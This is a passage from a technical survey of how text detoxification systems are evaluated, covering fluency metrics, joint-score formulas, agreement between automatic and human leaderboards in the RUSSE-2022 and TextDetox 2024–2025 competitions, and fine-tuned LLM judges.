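English is an exception, with a correlation of −0.26, mainly because the copy, the deletion baseline and one team that masks toxic words have low fluency scores despite staying close to the source. The low score is reasonable for deletion but harder to interpret for the copy, because human raters compare a rewrite's fluency with the source's, and a copy cannot do worse than its source. XCOMET-lite may be penalizing the source's typos or the swear words that the reference lacks.

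The references score below the maximum even though XCOMET-lite compares each of them with itself, and in Amharic they average only 0.846. An Amharic system that scores 0.80 for fluency may therefore be more fluent, relative to what is achievable in its language, than a German system that scores 0.90.

### Why fluency is hard to validate

Fluency ratings are so skewed towards "fluent" that, as explained earlier, even a perfect metric would have a low correlation with them. If 99% of the rewrites pass, the maximum correlation is 0.17, so a correlation of 0.15 could come from a nearly perfect metric. The problem is likely to grow as models improve, and Logacheva and colleagues already found that automatic metrics tend to be less reliable for better models.

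The ratings also measure fluency relative to the source, which most metrics don't. For example, if the source is "u r wrong idiot", the rewrites "u r wrong" and "You are wrong." are both at least as fluent, so the raters' answers give each a final score of 1. Perplexity or a CoLA classifier will probably score the second much higher. This difference lowers the metric's correlation with the ratings, even if the metric measures the fluency of standard English correctly.

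A metric that reads the source text has the information it needs to compare the rewrite with it, but it may correlate with human fluency ratings by detecting something other than fluency. A system that often garbles its sentences will usually lose meaning too, so a metric that measured only meaning would still agree to some extent with fluency ratings. Neither human ratings of ordinary output nor a higher correlation can distinguish a measure of fluency from a measure of meaning.

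Evaluators could test a fluency metric by planting errors in fluent rewrites that keep the meaning. The score should fall when they introduce a wrong word ending or remove a preposition, but stay the same when they change "Leeds" to "York", which alters the meaning and not the fluency. The failure of the first Russian classifier suggests that the planted errors should imitate the ones that systems make, since random corruption is too easy to spot.

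### Standard grammar or the fluency of the source?

TextDetox 2025 used more than one standard of fluency. In the overview, Dementieva and colleagues define fluency as resembling a native speaker's language, without spelling mistakes. But the people who wrote the references were allowed to leave minor mistakes in them. The Tatar annotators had to preserve the original spelling, even when a post was written only in Russian letters. Some Tatar references that followed these instructions would therefore be disfluent by the overview's definition.

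When a platform suggests a politer version of a user's own message, it makes sense to expect the rewrite to be only as fluent as the original. The user asked for help with the insult, and corrected grammar can make the message sound like someone else's. *Detoxifying Text with MaRCo* shows one rewrite that keeps "ain't nobody got time" and another that changes it to "nobody has time". The first is normal grammar in African American English, but a classifier trained on standard sentences may give it a lower score. A system tuned to such a classifier could learn to remove dialect along with toxicity.

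Standard grammar is the better requirement when a company rewrites toxic output from its own chatbot, because readers will blame the company for any mistakes. It is also better for text used to train other models, which would otherwise learn to reproduce the errors.

Evaluators who use the source as their standard can apply the same scorer to both texts and check whether the rewrite scores worse. In the perplexity example, the deletion has 4.4 times the perplexity of its source, while the reference has about the same perplexity as the source. Comparing the two texts would stop a metric from penalizing a rewrite for slang that was already in the source. It would also combine the errors of two measurements, and the toxic source could still look more fluent than a good rewrite if it contains a swear word to which the model gives a high probability.

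## Combining the scores, and whether the ranking matches people's

A leaderboard needs one number per system, so evaluators have to combine the scores for non-toxicity, similarity and fluency. How they do so affects which systems win, even if all three scores are accurate.

### The joint score

Written out, the joint score introduced earlier is

J = (1/n) Σ STA(yᵢ) × SIM(xᵢ, yᵢ) × FL(yᵢ)

Here n is the number of test sentences, xᵢ is a source sentence and yᵢ is its rewrite. A rewrite that scores 0 on any of the three criteria gets 0 overall.

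Logacheva and colleagues trace the combined score to a 2018 paper by Xu and colleagues, who took the geometric or harmonic mean of the style and content scores. In 2019, Pang and Gimpel added fluency and took the geometric mean of the scores for the whole test set. In 2020, Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer instead multiplied the scores of each sentence. David Dale and colleagues used this version for English detoxification in 2021, and the competitions adopted it.

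Multiplying first and averaging afterwards makes a difference. Suppose two systems each rewrite two sentences, and the brackets give the scores for non-toxicity and similarity:

| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Product of the averages | Average of the products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.25 | 0 |
| System B | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

System A wrote one harmless sentence with the wrong meaning and one faithful sentence that is still toxic. Neither is usable, and only the average of the products reflects this. For two scores a and b, the two methods differ by the covariance:

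mean(a × b) = mean(a) × mean(b) + cov(a, b)

The covariance is negative if a system tends to do well on one test for the same sentences where it does badly on the other, as the deletion baseline in RUSSE-2022 did. Raters passed 39% of its rewrites for toxicity, 71% for meaning and 73% for fluency. The product of these shares is 20%, but only 16% of the rewrites passed all three tests, because deleting the toxic words often damaged the sentence. For ruT5-clean, the best entry, the product is 62% and the share that passed all three is 63%, so its failures fell on the same sentences slightly more often than they would by chance.

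J is a pass rate only if every score is 0 or 1. Otherwise, a J of 0.73 could mean that 73% of the rewrites are perfect and the rest score 0, or that every rewrite scores 0.9 on all three criteria.

Continuous scores also give the three demands unequal influence. A score that ranges from 0.9 to 1 can change the product by about a tenth, while one that ranges from 0.3 to 0.9 can triple it. TextDetox 2024 used chrF as its third factor, so a perfect paraphrase with a chrF of 0.58 could not get a joint score above 0.58. *SynthDetoxM* (2025), a paper on LLM-generated training data for detoxification, warns that chrF may distort J.

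### Means, sums and thresholds

Other formulas penalize a single bad score more or less heavily. This table applies six rules to three invented rewrites, with scores for non-toxicity, similarity and fluency in that order. The weights and thresholds come from AMEND, a detoxification system described below.

| Rule | Change of topic (1, 0.1, 1) | Partly cleaned (0.6, 0.8, 0.8) | Near miss (1, 0.7, 1) |
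|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Weighted sum (0.55, 0.30, 0.15) | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Geometric mean | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Product | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Thresholds (similarity 0.72, fluency 0.70) | reject | accept | reject |

*Human Judgement as a Compass to Navigate Automatic Metrics for Formality Transfer* (2022) lists two overall scores in its survey of 45 style transfer papers, the geometric mean and the harmonic mean. The geometric mean is the cube root of the product of STA, SIM and FL, and the harmonic mean is 3 divided by the sum of 1/STA, 1/SIM and 1/FL. Both fall to zero if any of the three scores does.

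The geometric mean puts single rewrites in the same order as the product, but averaging it over many rewrites can reverse the order of two systems. A system with one perfect and one worthless rewrite gets 0.5 under either rule. A system whose two rewrites each have a product of 0.4 gets a J of 0.4, but its average geometric mean is 0.74. J therefore ranks the sometimes excellent system above the consistently mediocre one, while the geometric mean reverses that order. A user who sees one suggestion at a time and can reject it is probably better served by the first system.

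*Methods for Detoxification of Texts for the Russian Language* takes the geometric mean of non-toxicity, similarity and the inverse of perplexity (1/PPL). Doubling the perplexity lowers this score by 21%, as much as halving the non-toxicity score does. One unusual word can easily double the perplexity, so the least reliable of the three measures may have the most influence on the result.

### A veto for meaning and fluency

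The main objection to weighted sums is that perfect scores for non-toxicity and fluency can make up for lost meaning. In the first column of the table, this lets the rewrite that changes the topic score 0.73 and beat the partly cleaned one. Wang (2026), in *AMEND*, calls this an evasion trap and proposes hard thresholds to avoid it.

AMEND prompts a language model to write up to three candidates: one with minimal edits, one with a calmer tone and one freer paraphrase. The same model then scores each candidate in three separate roles, without information about how the candidate was produced. A candidate is eligible only if its similarity is at least 0.72 and its fluency at least 0.70. Among eligible candidates, the system selects the one with the highest weighted sum:

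U = 0.55 × (1 − toxicity) + 0.30 × similarity + 0.15 × fluency

If no candidate is eligible, the system accepts none of them.

Thresholds reject rewrites that change the topic, but they also reject good candidates that fall just short. The near miss in the table is harmless and fluent, yet it fails because its similarity is 0.70 and the threshold is 0.72. The right threshold also depends on the scorer, since LaBSE would score many of the Russian human references below 0.72. This selection step has no threshold for toxicity, so a candidate that is still rude can be selected if the others fail the meaning threshold.

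Multiplying the scores already penalizes a change of topic heavily, so Wang's objection applies mainly to adding them. Thresholds are more useful for choosing a rewrite to show a user than for ranking systems, since a user needs a rewrite that is good enough on every criterion.

Wang's experiments don't test the thresholds directly, because none compares them with a weighted sum on the same candidates. Choosing among three kinds of candidate did raise Wang's joint score on 100 ParaDetox sentences, from 0.54 for the best single kind to 0.59.

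That joint score is itself crude. It multiplies a check for listed toxic words, the overlap of single words with the reference, and a fluency score based on surface features such as spacing and leftover deletion markers. On a second set of 100 sentences, a baseline that masks toxic words got 1.00 on the toxicity check and 0.74 for word overlap, but its fluency score of 0.37 brought its joint score down to 0.28. A program that deleted the same words without leaving a marker might get a joint score of around 0.74, higher than the 0.66 of the final version of AMEND.

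### Agreement on single rewrites

Combining three weak metrics can produce something worse than any of them. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* took the established metric that agreed best with people on each demand and calculated the geometric mean of the three. These are the correlations with overall human ratings of detoxified text:

| Combination | English, Pearson | English, Spearman | Hindi, Pearson | Hindi, Spearman |
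|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best established metrics | −0.04 | −0.18 | 0.07 | −0.19 |
| Best newly applied metrics | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| The same, with hybrids added | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

GPT-4, prompted to rate overall quality, reached a Pearson correlation of 0.65 in English and 0.62 in Hindi.

Two things may explain why the established metrics fail. Similarity to the source falls when a system removes more toxicity, so the similarity and toxicity scores partly cancel out. Perplexity also varies far more than the other two measures and may dominate the mean. As with the study's hybrid metrics, all three rows look better than they should because the metrics were chosen using the test ratings. It is also unclear where the detoxification ratings came from. The English sentiment ratings, which do come from people, show a similar pattern. Their Spearman correlation is 0.02 with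 the established combination and 0.33 with the newly applied one.

Protasov and colleagues compared three versions of J on the TextDetox 2024 ratings:

- The 2024 formula multiplies the classifier's probability, the LaBSE similarity to the source and chrF. It had the lowest correlation with people in all nine languages.
- The revised formula multiplies the relative toxicity score, the weighted similarity to source and reference, and XCOMET-lite. It did best in Amharic, Arabic, German, Hindi and Russian, and TextDetox 2025 used it.
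- A shorter formula multiplies only the relative toxicity score and XCOMET-lite. It did best in Chinese, English, Spanish and Ukrainian.

The shorter formula works because XCOMET-lite responds to errors of meaning as well as grammar. The revised formula therefore counts meaning roughly twice, which seems to help in languages where embedding similarity to the source agrees well with ratings of meaning. This holds for four of the five languages with the best agreement (Amharic, Arabic, German and Hindi), but not for Chinese.

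The revised formula also correlated most strongly with the 2022 Russian ratings, which came from different raters and covered different systems. Its advantage is therefore less likely to be specific to one competition.

### The Russian leaderboards of 2022

Organisers mainly need to know whether J puts whole systems in the right order. Logacheva and colleagues tested this with all 13,125 rewrites from RUSSE-2022. Their automatic J used a toxicity classifier, LaBSE similarity to the source and a classifier trained to recognise corrupted sentences. They left the references out of the formula because most style transfer tasks have none.

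| System | Automatic J | Rank | Human J | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adversarial | 0.87 | 1 | 0.02 | 15 |
| ruT5-finetune | 0.82 | 2 | 0.56 | 7 |
| ruT5-large | 0.78 | 3 | 0.60 | 4 |
| ruT5-clean | 0.71 | 4 | 0.63 | 2 |
| lewis | 0.66 | 5 | 0.58 | 5 |
| ruGPT3-XL | 0.61 | 6 | 0.50 | 9 |
| ruT5 baseline | 0.56 | 7 | 0.61 | 3 |
| ruPrompts-plus | 0.54 | 8 | 0.57 | 6 |
| ruPrompts baseline | 0.53 | 9 | 0.49 | 10 |
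| ruT5-preproc | 0.52 | 10 | 0.51 | 8 |
| Human references | 0.49 | 11 | 0.65 | 1 |
| ruGPT3-filter | 0.48 | 12 | 0.45 | 11 |
| RoBERTa-replace | 0.44 | 13 | 0.17 | 12 |
| Deletion | 0.41 | 14 | 0.16 | 13 |
| Copy | 0.24 | 15 | 0.11 | 14 |

The system that ranked first on automatic metrics ranked last with human raters. Its team had added artificial sentences with very high metric scores to the training data. The references ranked 11th on automatic metrics but first with human raters.

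The ruT5-large team generated 20 candidates for each source and kept the one with the highest J. Its automatic score was 0.78, compared with 0.56 for the smaller ruT5 baseline, but people rated the two almost equally, at 0.60 and 0.61. The ruT5-finetune team trained only on pairs that scored above 0.5 on all three measures, and fell from second in the automatic ranking to seventh in the human one.

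The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 0.35. It rises to 0.66 when the adversarial system is removed, and to 0.82 when the references are removed as well. Most of that agreement comes from identifying the weak systems. Among the nine best of the remaining 13, the correlation is only 0.47.

Leaving out awkward entries after seeing the results makes the metric look better than it is. A public leaderboard encourages teams to build systems that exploit the metric, and the metric will underrate systems that write like people, as it did the references.

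Logacheva and colleagues report Spearman correlations at three levels, each comparing an automatic score with the matching human one:

| | Single rewrites | System scores | System ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.418 | 0.376 | −0.437 |
| Meaning | 0.251 | 0.031 | −0.126 |
| Fluency | 0.015 | 0.288 | 0.037 |
| Joint score | 0.141 | 0.350 | 0.178 |

For single rewrites, the joint correlation is very low, at 0.141. Skewed ratings cannot explain this, because about 44% of all rewrites passed the three tests, which allows a correlation as high as 0.86.

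The last two columns should be identical, because Spearman's coefficient converts scores to ranks. Recomputing the joint score's correlation from the published leaderboards gives 0.350, not 0.178, so the last column probably contains an error. Dementieva and colleagues later updated the automatic metrics for Russian and found better agreement for both scores and ranks.

### Less reliable for better systems

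Logacheva and colleagues also calculated the correlations separately for each system. The toxicity classifier's scores correlated best with human ratings on the deletion baseline and RoBERTa-replace, the two systems that remove or replace individual toxic words. A classifier can easily detect whether their output still contains an obvious swear word. The correlation was lowest for the adversarial system and the human references. Fluency was also harder to judge for the T5 models, which paraphrase more freely, than for the systems that replace words.

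They conclude that automatic evaluation may fail to tell good systems apart, which is what researchers most need it to do. This matters more now than in 2022, because most current systems are language models that paraphrase freely.

Part of the effect is statistical. Raters found 43% of RoBERTa-replace's output non-toxic, which allows a Spearman correlation of up to 0.86. They found 89% of the references non-toxic, which limits the correlation to 0.54. A classifier that was equally accurate on both would therefore seem less reliable on the references. The adversarial system's 25% pass rate allows a correlation of up to 0.75, so the low agreement there reflects real errors by the classifier.

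The ranking of the nine better systems is consistent with the correlations within systems. Their human scores range from 0.49 to 0.63, while their automatic scores range from 0.52 to 0.82. The automatic metrics therefore gave widely different scores to systems that people rated similarly.

### The case for chrF and BERTScore

Comparing rewrites with a reference at first seems to match human ratings better. Across the 15 entries, the chrF score has a Spearman correlation of 0.735 with the human joint score, about twice that of the automatic J score. Logacheva and colleagues suggest that chrF could replace human evaluation to some extent.

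Much of this advantage comes from the two unusual entries. chrF naturally ranks the references first, and it ranks the adversarial system near the bottom. Without these two entries, its correlation with the human ranking is 0.67, compared with 0.82 for J. chrF is better than J at giving a low rank to that adversarial system, but no better at ranking the ordinary systems.

ChrF correlates only weakly with the human toxicity scores (0.223). An unchanged copy of the toxic text gets a chrF of 0.56, the same as two competent systems and more than ruT5-finetune, so anyone using chrF alone could mistake a program that changes nothing for a competent one.

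BERTScore had the highest correlation with the human joint ranking, 0.661, just ahead of ROUGE-L, another measure of word overlap, at 0.657. BERTScore's correlation with the toxicity ranking was −0.710, so systems with higher BERTScores tended to leave more toxicity. These figures also come from the analysis of ranks that seems to contain an error. That analysis gives 0.325 for chrF, but the leaderboards reproduce the figure of 0.735. The evidence for BERTScore is weak until someone recalculates its correlations.

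A reference-based metric could still be useful as a warning. If a system has an excellent J but an ordinary chrF, as the adversarial system did, a developer should read a sample of its rewrites before trusting J.

### The nine-language leaderboards of 2024

The 2024 formula does compare rewrites with a reference, through its third factor, chrF. Dementieva and colleagues published an automatic and a human leaderboard for the competition. The table shows the top systems and those whose ranks differed most between the two leaderboards. Ranks are among the 18 systems that people rated in all nine languages, and "=" marks a tie.

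| System | Method | Automatic J (rank) | Human J (rank) | English: automatic rank | English: human rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SomethingAwful | prompted Llama 3 | 0.431 (5) | 0.774 (1) | 5 | 4 |
| SmurfCat | fine-tuned mT0 | 0.523 (1) | 0.741 (2) | 1 | 7 |
| VitalyProtasov | fine-tuned mT0 | 0.445 (3) | 0.723 (3) | 4 | 15 |
| nikita.sushko | fine-tuned mT0 | 0.465 (2) | 0.712 (4) | 2 | 14 |
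| erehulka | prompted Llama 3 | 0.435 (4) | 0.708 (5) | 3 | 3 |
| mkrisnai | prompted GPT-3.5 | 0.324 (9) | 0.681 (7) | 10 | 2 |
| cake | prompted Kimi.AI | 0.316 (10=) | 0.654 (8) | 17 | 1 |
| SINAI | prompted GPT-3.5 | 0.309 (14) | 0.576 (10) | 16 | 5 |
| Deletion | word list | 0.302 (15) | 0.560 (12) | 13 | 18 |
| gangopsa | mixed | 0.315 (12=) | 0.500 (17) | 11 | 9= |

On the nine-language averages, the two rankings agree well. The same five systems are at the top of both, and the largest move is about five places. The agreement within single languages is much lower. These are the Spearman correlations between the automatic and human joint scores of the 18 systems, calculated from the published leaderboards:

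| Language | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|
| Nine-language average | 0.89 |
| German | 0.80 |
| Arabic | 0.78 |
| Ukrainian | 0.74 |
| Hindi | 0.66 |
| Russian | 0.65 |
| Spanish | 0.65 |
| Amharic | 0.57 |
| Chinese | 0.25 |
| English | 0.05 |

With 18 systems, a correlation near zero has a margin of error of about ±0.5, so the order of the languages is uncertain. But English is so far below German that the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

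The averages agree better partly because some systems failed completely in certain languages, which almost any metric can detect. For example, people gave ZhongyuLuo 0.009 in German and gangopsa 0.003 in Russian. In English, every system except deletion had a human score between 0.67 and 0.91, so the metric had to distinguish between fairly good systems.

In English, all eight systems that prompted a large language model ranked at least as high with human judges as they did on the automatic metrics, while all six fine-tuned mT0 and mT5 models ranked lower. The fine-tuned models had learned from human-written pairs and probably imitate the wording of the references, which raises their chrF scores. The prompted models paraphrase more freely. The system that people liked best in English came 17th of 18 in the automatic ranking.

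Another possible cause, according to Dementieva and colleagues, is that some teams optimised their models for the metrics on the automatic leaderboard, which all participants could see. SmurfCat selected its rewrites with two of the scoring models and still came second in the human ranking, so this selection did not ruin its rewrites.

Adding chrF also made the formula favor the human references, which it had previously underrated. In 2022, the formula ranked them 11th, although people ranked them first. In 2024, the references got perfect chrF scores because they were compared with themselves, and no team beat their automatic score in any language except Hindi. Yet people preferred at least one system to the references in English, Spanish and German. In German, they preferred eight of the 18 systems.

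The scale of J also differs between languages, which affects the overall ranking. The references had an automatic J of 0.201 in Chinese and 0.298 in Hindi, compared with about 0.6 to 0.8 in the other languages, yet people rated the Chinese and Hindi references highest. The classifier or the similarity score must have lowered J for these references, since chrF cannot have.

The 18 systems' automatic scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.18 in Chinese, compared with 0.02 to 0.68 in German, so Chinese had little influence on the automatic average. Team cake had the best human score in Chinese, 0.838, but an automatic score of 0.086. Matching the highest automatic score in Chinese, 0.178, would have raised the team's nine-language average by only 0.01. Averaging each system's ranks across languages, instead of its raw J scores, would give the languages equal weight, but it would not correct a metric that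 ranks the systems wrongly within a language.

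## LLM judges

Automatic metrics tend to underrate free paraphrases, which most current systems write. Evaluators have therefore begun to use a large language model as the rater. They give it the texts and a written question, then convert its answer into a score. An LLM judge doesn't need a reference, and the question can state which change of style is intended. In the planted-error test by Pauli and colleagues, a Llama 3 model prompted this way agreed with people on meaning more closely than any other method did.

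### The three prompts

Protasov and colleagues wrote one prompt for each of the three demands, and TextDetox 2025 used the same ones.

| Question | Texts shown | Allowed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text natural and fluent? | one text | yes, partially, no |
| Do the two texts mean the same? | two texts | yes, no |
| Which text is more toxic? | two texts | text 1, text 2, none |

The judge chooses from the same answers as the human raters in TextDetox 2024, and the organisers score them in the same way. The judge's results therefore have the same weakness as the pairwise question about toxicity, which is that a rewrite can get full marks and still be an insult.

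Each prompt also contains two or three solved examples, which set the standard for the judge's ratings. The fluency prompt uses "The cat sat on the mat dog argh adfsdf" as its example of partially fluent text and a string of random letters and digits as its example of text that isn't fluent. Detoxification systems rarely produce text this garbled. The examples therefore give the judge little basis for marking down "What the is this about?", which is ungrammatical but made up of English words.

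The fluency prompt also shows the judge only one text, but the final human score depends on whether the rewrite is at least as fluent as its source. An evaluator could have the judge rate both texts and compare the answers, but neither Protasov and colleagues nor the 2025 organisers report doing so.

The toxicity examples are just as easy. One compares "I hate you" with "I love you", and the only pair labelled "none" consists of two compliments. No example compares two insults of different strength, as the judge must do when a system removes a swear word but leaves the rest of the insult. A judge may also favor whichever text comes first. Human raters saw the source and the rewrite in random order, and an evaluator can guard against this bias by running the judge on each pair in both orders.

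The meaning prompt doesn't mention detoxification, so the judge has to infer from one example that a milder wording of an insult can count as the same meaning. For sentiment transfer, *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* uses a more explicit prompt that instructs the judge to consider only the information in the sentences and ignore the intended change of sentiment. A similar instruction would suit detoxification, where the main difficulty is determining whether a rewrite has lost content or only anger.

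### Grades or yes and no

The same study asked GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 8B for ratings from 1 to 5, and also for a 0 or 1 on whether the style had changed. GPT-4 did better on the five-point scale. Its Pearson correlation with the style ratings of English detoxified text was 0.74 on that scale and 0.61 with the 0-or-1 answers. Llama did better with the 0-or-1 answers, especially on sentiment transfer, where its correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.49 in English and from −0.11 to 0.50 in Hindi. Llama could apparently tell whether the sentiment had changed, but could not use a five-point scale sensibly.

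The answer format also affects comparisons between judges and metrics. If people answer yes or no, a judge that answers yes or no can reach a Spearman correlation of 1 by giving the same answers, whereas a finely graded metric is subject to the limit described earlier. Some of an LLM judge's advantage over a classifier may therefore come from having the same answer options as the raters. If a graded metric beats a yes-or-no judge, the difference in correlation understates the metric's advantage.

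### Fine-tuning a judge on human ratings

Instead of relying on a prompt alone, researchers can train a judge on examples that people have rated. Both Protasov and colleagues and Dementieva and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B, a model small enough to run on a single graphics card. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and learns a small correction to it:

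W = W₀ + (α/r)AB

A has only r columns and B only r rows, so with r = 8, correcting a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix takes 65,536 trained numbers instead of 16.8 million. Setting α = 16 doubles the correction. The researchers trained a separate set of corrections for each question and went through the training data twice.

For the TextDetox 2025 competition, Dementieva and colleagues tuned Llama and Qwen-3-8B, using 12,279 rated pairs for training and 4,320 for testing. They also prompted six other models without tuning them. The tuned Llama agreed most closely with human ratings of toxicity and meaning in most languages, so it became the competition's judge.

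The overview lists TextDetox 2024 and RUSSE-2022 as the sources of the training pairs. But the training and test pairs add up to 16,599, one fewer than the 16,600 pairs in TextDetox 2024 alone, so the organisers probably left out the Russian ratings from 2022.

The test set of 4,320 pairs does not match the split that Protasov and colleagues describe either. They held out six whole systems, which would give 4,000, 4,700 or 5,400 test pairs, depending on how many of the six covered only English and Russian. The competition's judge may therefore have been trained on other rewrites by the systems in its test set, which would make the test easier.

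The training data also contain no ratings of human references, since all 20 rated systems were programs. But the judge had to rate the references in 2025.

### Agreement with people

*Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* reports these Pearson correlations for judges that gave grades from 1 to 5:

| Judge and task | Style | Meaning | Fluency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, English detoxification | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.65 |
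| Llama 3.1 8B, English detoxification | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4, Hindi detoxification | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Hindi detoxification | 0.20 | 0.28 | −0.01 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4, English sentiment transfer | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, English sentiment transfer | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

The doubt about who produced the detoxification ratings is most serious here. If GPT-4 itself produced them, its 0.74 would mainly measure its consistency with itself. The sentiment rows are safer because people did rate those outputs, and they support the broad conclusions that GPT-4 is very good at judging whether the style has changed but only moderately good at judging meaning. On meaning, plain cosine similarity has a higher Pearson correlation with the sentiment ratings than GPT-4 does (0.54 against 0.42), but a lower Spearman correlation (0.27 against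 0.36).

The competition's judge is also a Llama 3.1 8B, so Llama's low correlations don't mean that an 8B model is too small for the task. The results suggest that a small model needs tuning before anyone uses it as a judge, though they are not directly comparable because the ratings and languages differ.

Protasov and colleagues tested their judges on ratings that were certainly human. For toxicity, prompted models beat the relative classifier score in every language except Chinese. GPT-4.1-mini did well in all nine languages, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was best in Russian. Tuning helped further: the tuned Llama had the highest correlation in Amharic, Chinese, English, German and Ukrainian, so it beat the classifier in Chinese too.

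The weighted embedding score beat all the prompted judges on meaning in Amharic, Arabic, Chinese, German, Hindi and Ukrainian. The researchers explain that comparing meanings is a matching problem, which suits embeddings. Another possible reason is that the raters preferred rewrites close to the source, a preference that an embedding score captures automatically and an untrained judge doesn't. The effect of tuning fits this explanation. After training on the ratings, Llama was at or near the top in every language except Spanish and Ukrainian. It could have learned to recognise meaning better or to share the raters' preference for small changes, and either would raise its correlation with the ratings.

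### The disagreement over fluency

The two papers draw different conclusions about fluency. Dementieva and colleagues found that every untuned judge had a correlation below 0.35 with human ratings, and considered none of them suitable. They also tried to tune both small models, but the tuned judges labelled every text fluent, so they dropped the experiment without reporting results. But the skewed labels limit a finely graded metric to a correlation of about 0.47, so 0.35 is less poor than it sounds.

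Protasov and colleagues report results for a tuned fluency judge, which they describe as using the same base model and LoRA settings. It had the highest correlation of all in English and was competitive in Chinese, but did much worse in the other languages. Their judge can't have given the same answer every time, because scores that don't vary can't correlate with anything.

Neither paper explains the difference. Protasov and colleagues may have used the probability of the answer "yes", which can vary even if "yes" is always the most likely answer. They may also have trained on the original three-grade ratings, which are less one-sided than the final scores if raters often chose "partially". Their published models cover only toxicity and meaning, so other researchers cannot run the fluency judge to find out.

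Among the untuned judges, Llama 3.3 70B did best on fluency in Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Ukrainian. XCOMET-lite clearly beat the prompted judges only in Amharic and Chinese. The competition kept XCOMET-lite as its fluency score, even though the best LLM judge agreed better with people in several languages.

### The two leaderboards of 2025

TextDetox 2025 published a ranking by automatic metrics during the competition and a second ranking by the LLM judge afterwards. The second replaced only two of the three factors:

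J = (judge's toxicity score) × (judge's meaning score) × XCOMET-lite

According to the appendix to the overview, the judge rated 100 sentences per language. But some of the average meaning scores are impossible with 100 yes-or-no answers. For example, 0.997 corresponds to 598 of 600, so the judge probably rated the whole test set.

The table shows how ten of the 20 systems moved. Ranks leave out the human references, and "=" marks a tie.

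| System | Method | Nine languages: metrics | Nine languages: judge | English rank: metrics | English rank: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDetox | prompted DeepSeek, best of several rewrites | 0.685 (2) | 0.812 (1) | 1 | 1= |
| ducanhhbtt | fine-tuned Gemma 3 | 0.685 (1) | 0.798 (2) | 2 | 5 |
| Pratham | mT0 with word lists | 0.676 (4) | 0.768 (4=) | 3 | 10= |
| mT0 baseline | fine-tuned mT0 | 0.675 (5=) | 0.768 (4=) | 4= | 10= |
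| Jiaozipi | prompted DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi | 0.656 (8=) | 0.768 (4=) | 8 | 4 |
| GPT-4 baseline | prompted | 0.637 (10) | 0.715 (14) | 10 | 6= |
| humairafaridq | prompted GPT-4o-mini | 0.636 (11) | 0.768 (4=) | 7 | 3 |
| d1n910 | prompted DeepSeek-R1 | 0.604 (15) | 0.742 (10) | 17 | 14 |
| o3-mini baseline | prompted | 0.562 (16) | 0.676 (16) | 12 | 1= |
| SomethingAwful | prompted Llama 3.1 | 0.549 (17) | 0.663 (17) | 16 | 8 |

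Across all 20 systems, the two nine-language rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.89. The correlation is 0.85 for the six new languages and 0.69 for English alone.

In English, o3-mini moves the most, rising from 12th with 0.688 to joint first with 0.893. Its fluency score is 0.904 on both lists, and its toxicity score hardly changes (0.981 and 0.992), so nearly all of the gain comes from the meaning score. Its free paraphrases averaged 0.768 on the embedding score, the second-lowest average in English, but the judge accepted the meaning of 99.5% of them.

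This correction is probably right. In TextDetox 2024, human raters of English placed prompted language models higher, and fine-tuned mT0 models lower, than the metrics did, and the judge mostly moves the two groups in the same directions. But the organisers collected no human ratings of the 2025 submissions, so the overview's statement that the new set-up agrees better with people is based on ratings of older systems.

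The judge has less influence on the English ranking than the name "LLM-as-a-Judge leaderboard" implies. Apart from the copy and deletion baselines, all 18 systems receive meaning scores between 0.87 and 0.995 and toxicity scores between 0.97 and 0.996 from the judge. Because most systems score near the maximum on both, their order depends largely on the fluency score, which comes from XCOMET-lite, a translation metric that uses the reference. Ranking these 18 systems by XCOMET-lite alone gives a Spearman correlation of 0.86 with their order on the judge's leaderboard.

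The same factor keeps o3-mini low in German, where it ranks 17th on both lists. It gets 0.880 for meaning from the judge but only 0.847 for fluency from XCOMET-lite, one of the lowest fluency scores in that language.

Teams couldn't optimise for the second leaderboard because the organisers ran the judge after the competition. The ducanhhbtt team, which wrote *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025*, generated three rewrites for each source and chose the one with the highest automatic joint score. It won the automatic ranking in both groups of languages and came second in both under the judge. Averaged over all 15 languages, however, it has the highest judge score of any team (0.767), so its success did not depend only on the metrics it had used for selection. The judge's toxicity and meaning models are now public, so future teams can also use them to select rewrites.

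### When systems beat the human references

No system had a higher average than the references on the automatic leaderboard. When the LLM judge does the scoring, at least one system clearly beats the references in English, Spanish, Russian, Ukrainian and Hebrew, and in French ducanhhbtt beats them by only 0.001. In Russian, 13 of the 20 systems beat the references. In Hebrew, 11 do, and the best system scores 0.681 compared with 0.528 for the references.

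The last column below estimates the joint score the references would have if the judge had given them the same meaning score as the best system.

| Language | References: J | References: meaning | Best system: J | Best system: meaning | References: J with the system's meaning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.846 | 0.960 | 0.893 | 0.995 | 0.87 |
| Spanish | 0.783 | 0.870 | 0.823 | 0.962 | 0.87 |
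| Russian | 0.783 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.963 | 0.89 |
| Ukrainian | 0.780 | 0.843 | 0.791 | 0.890 | 0.82 |
| Hebrew | 0.528 | 0.580 | 0.681 | 0.908 | 0.81 |

Outside English, the references lose only because of their meaning scores. In English, they also have a lower fluency score than the best systems.

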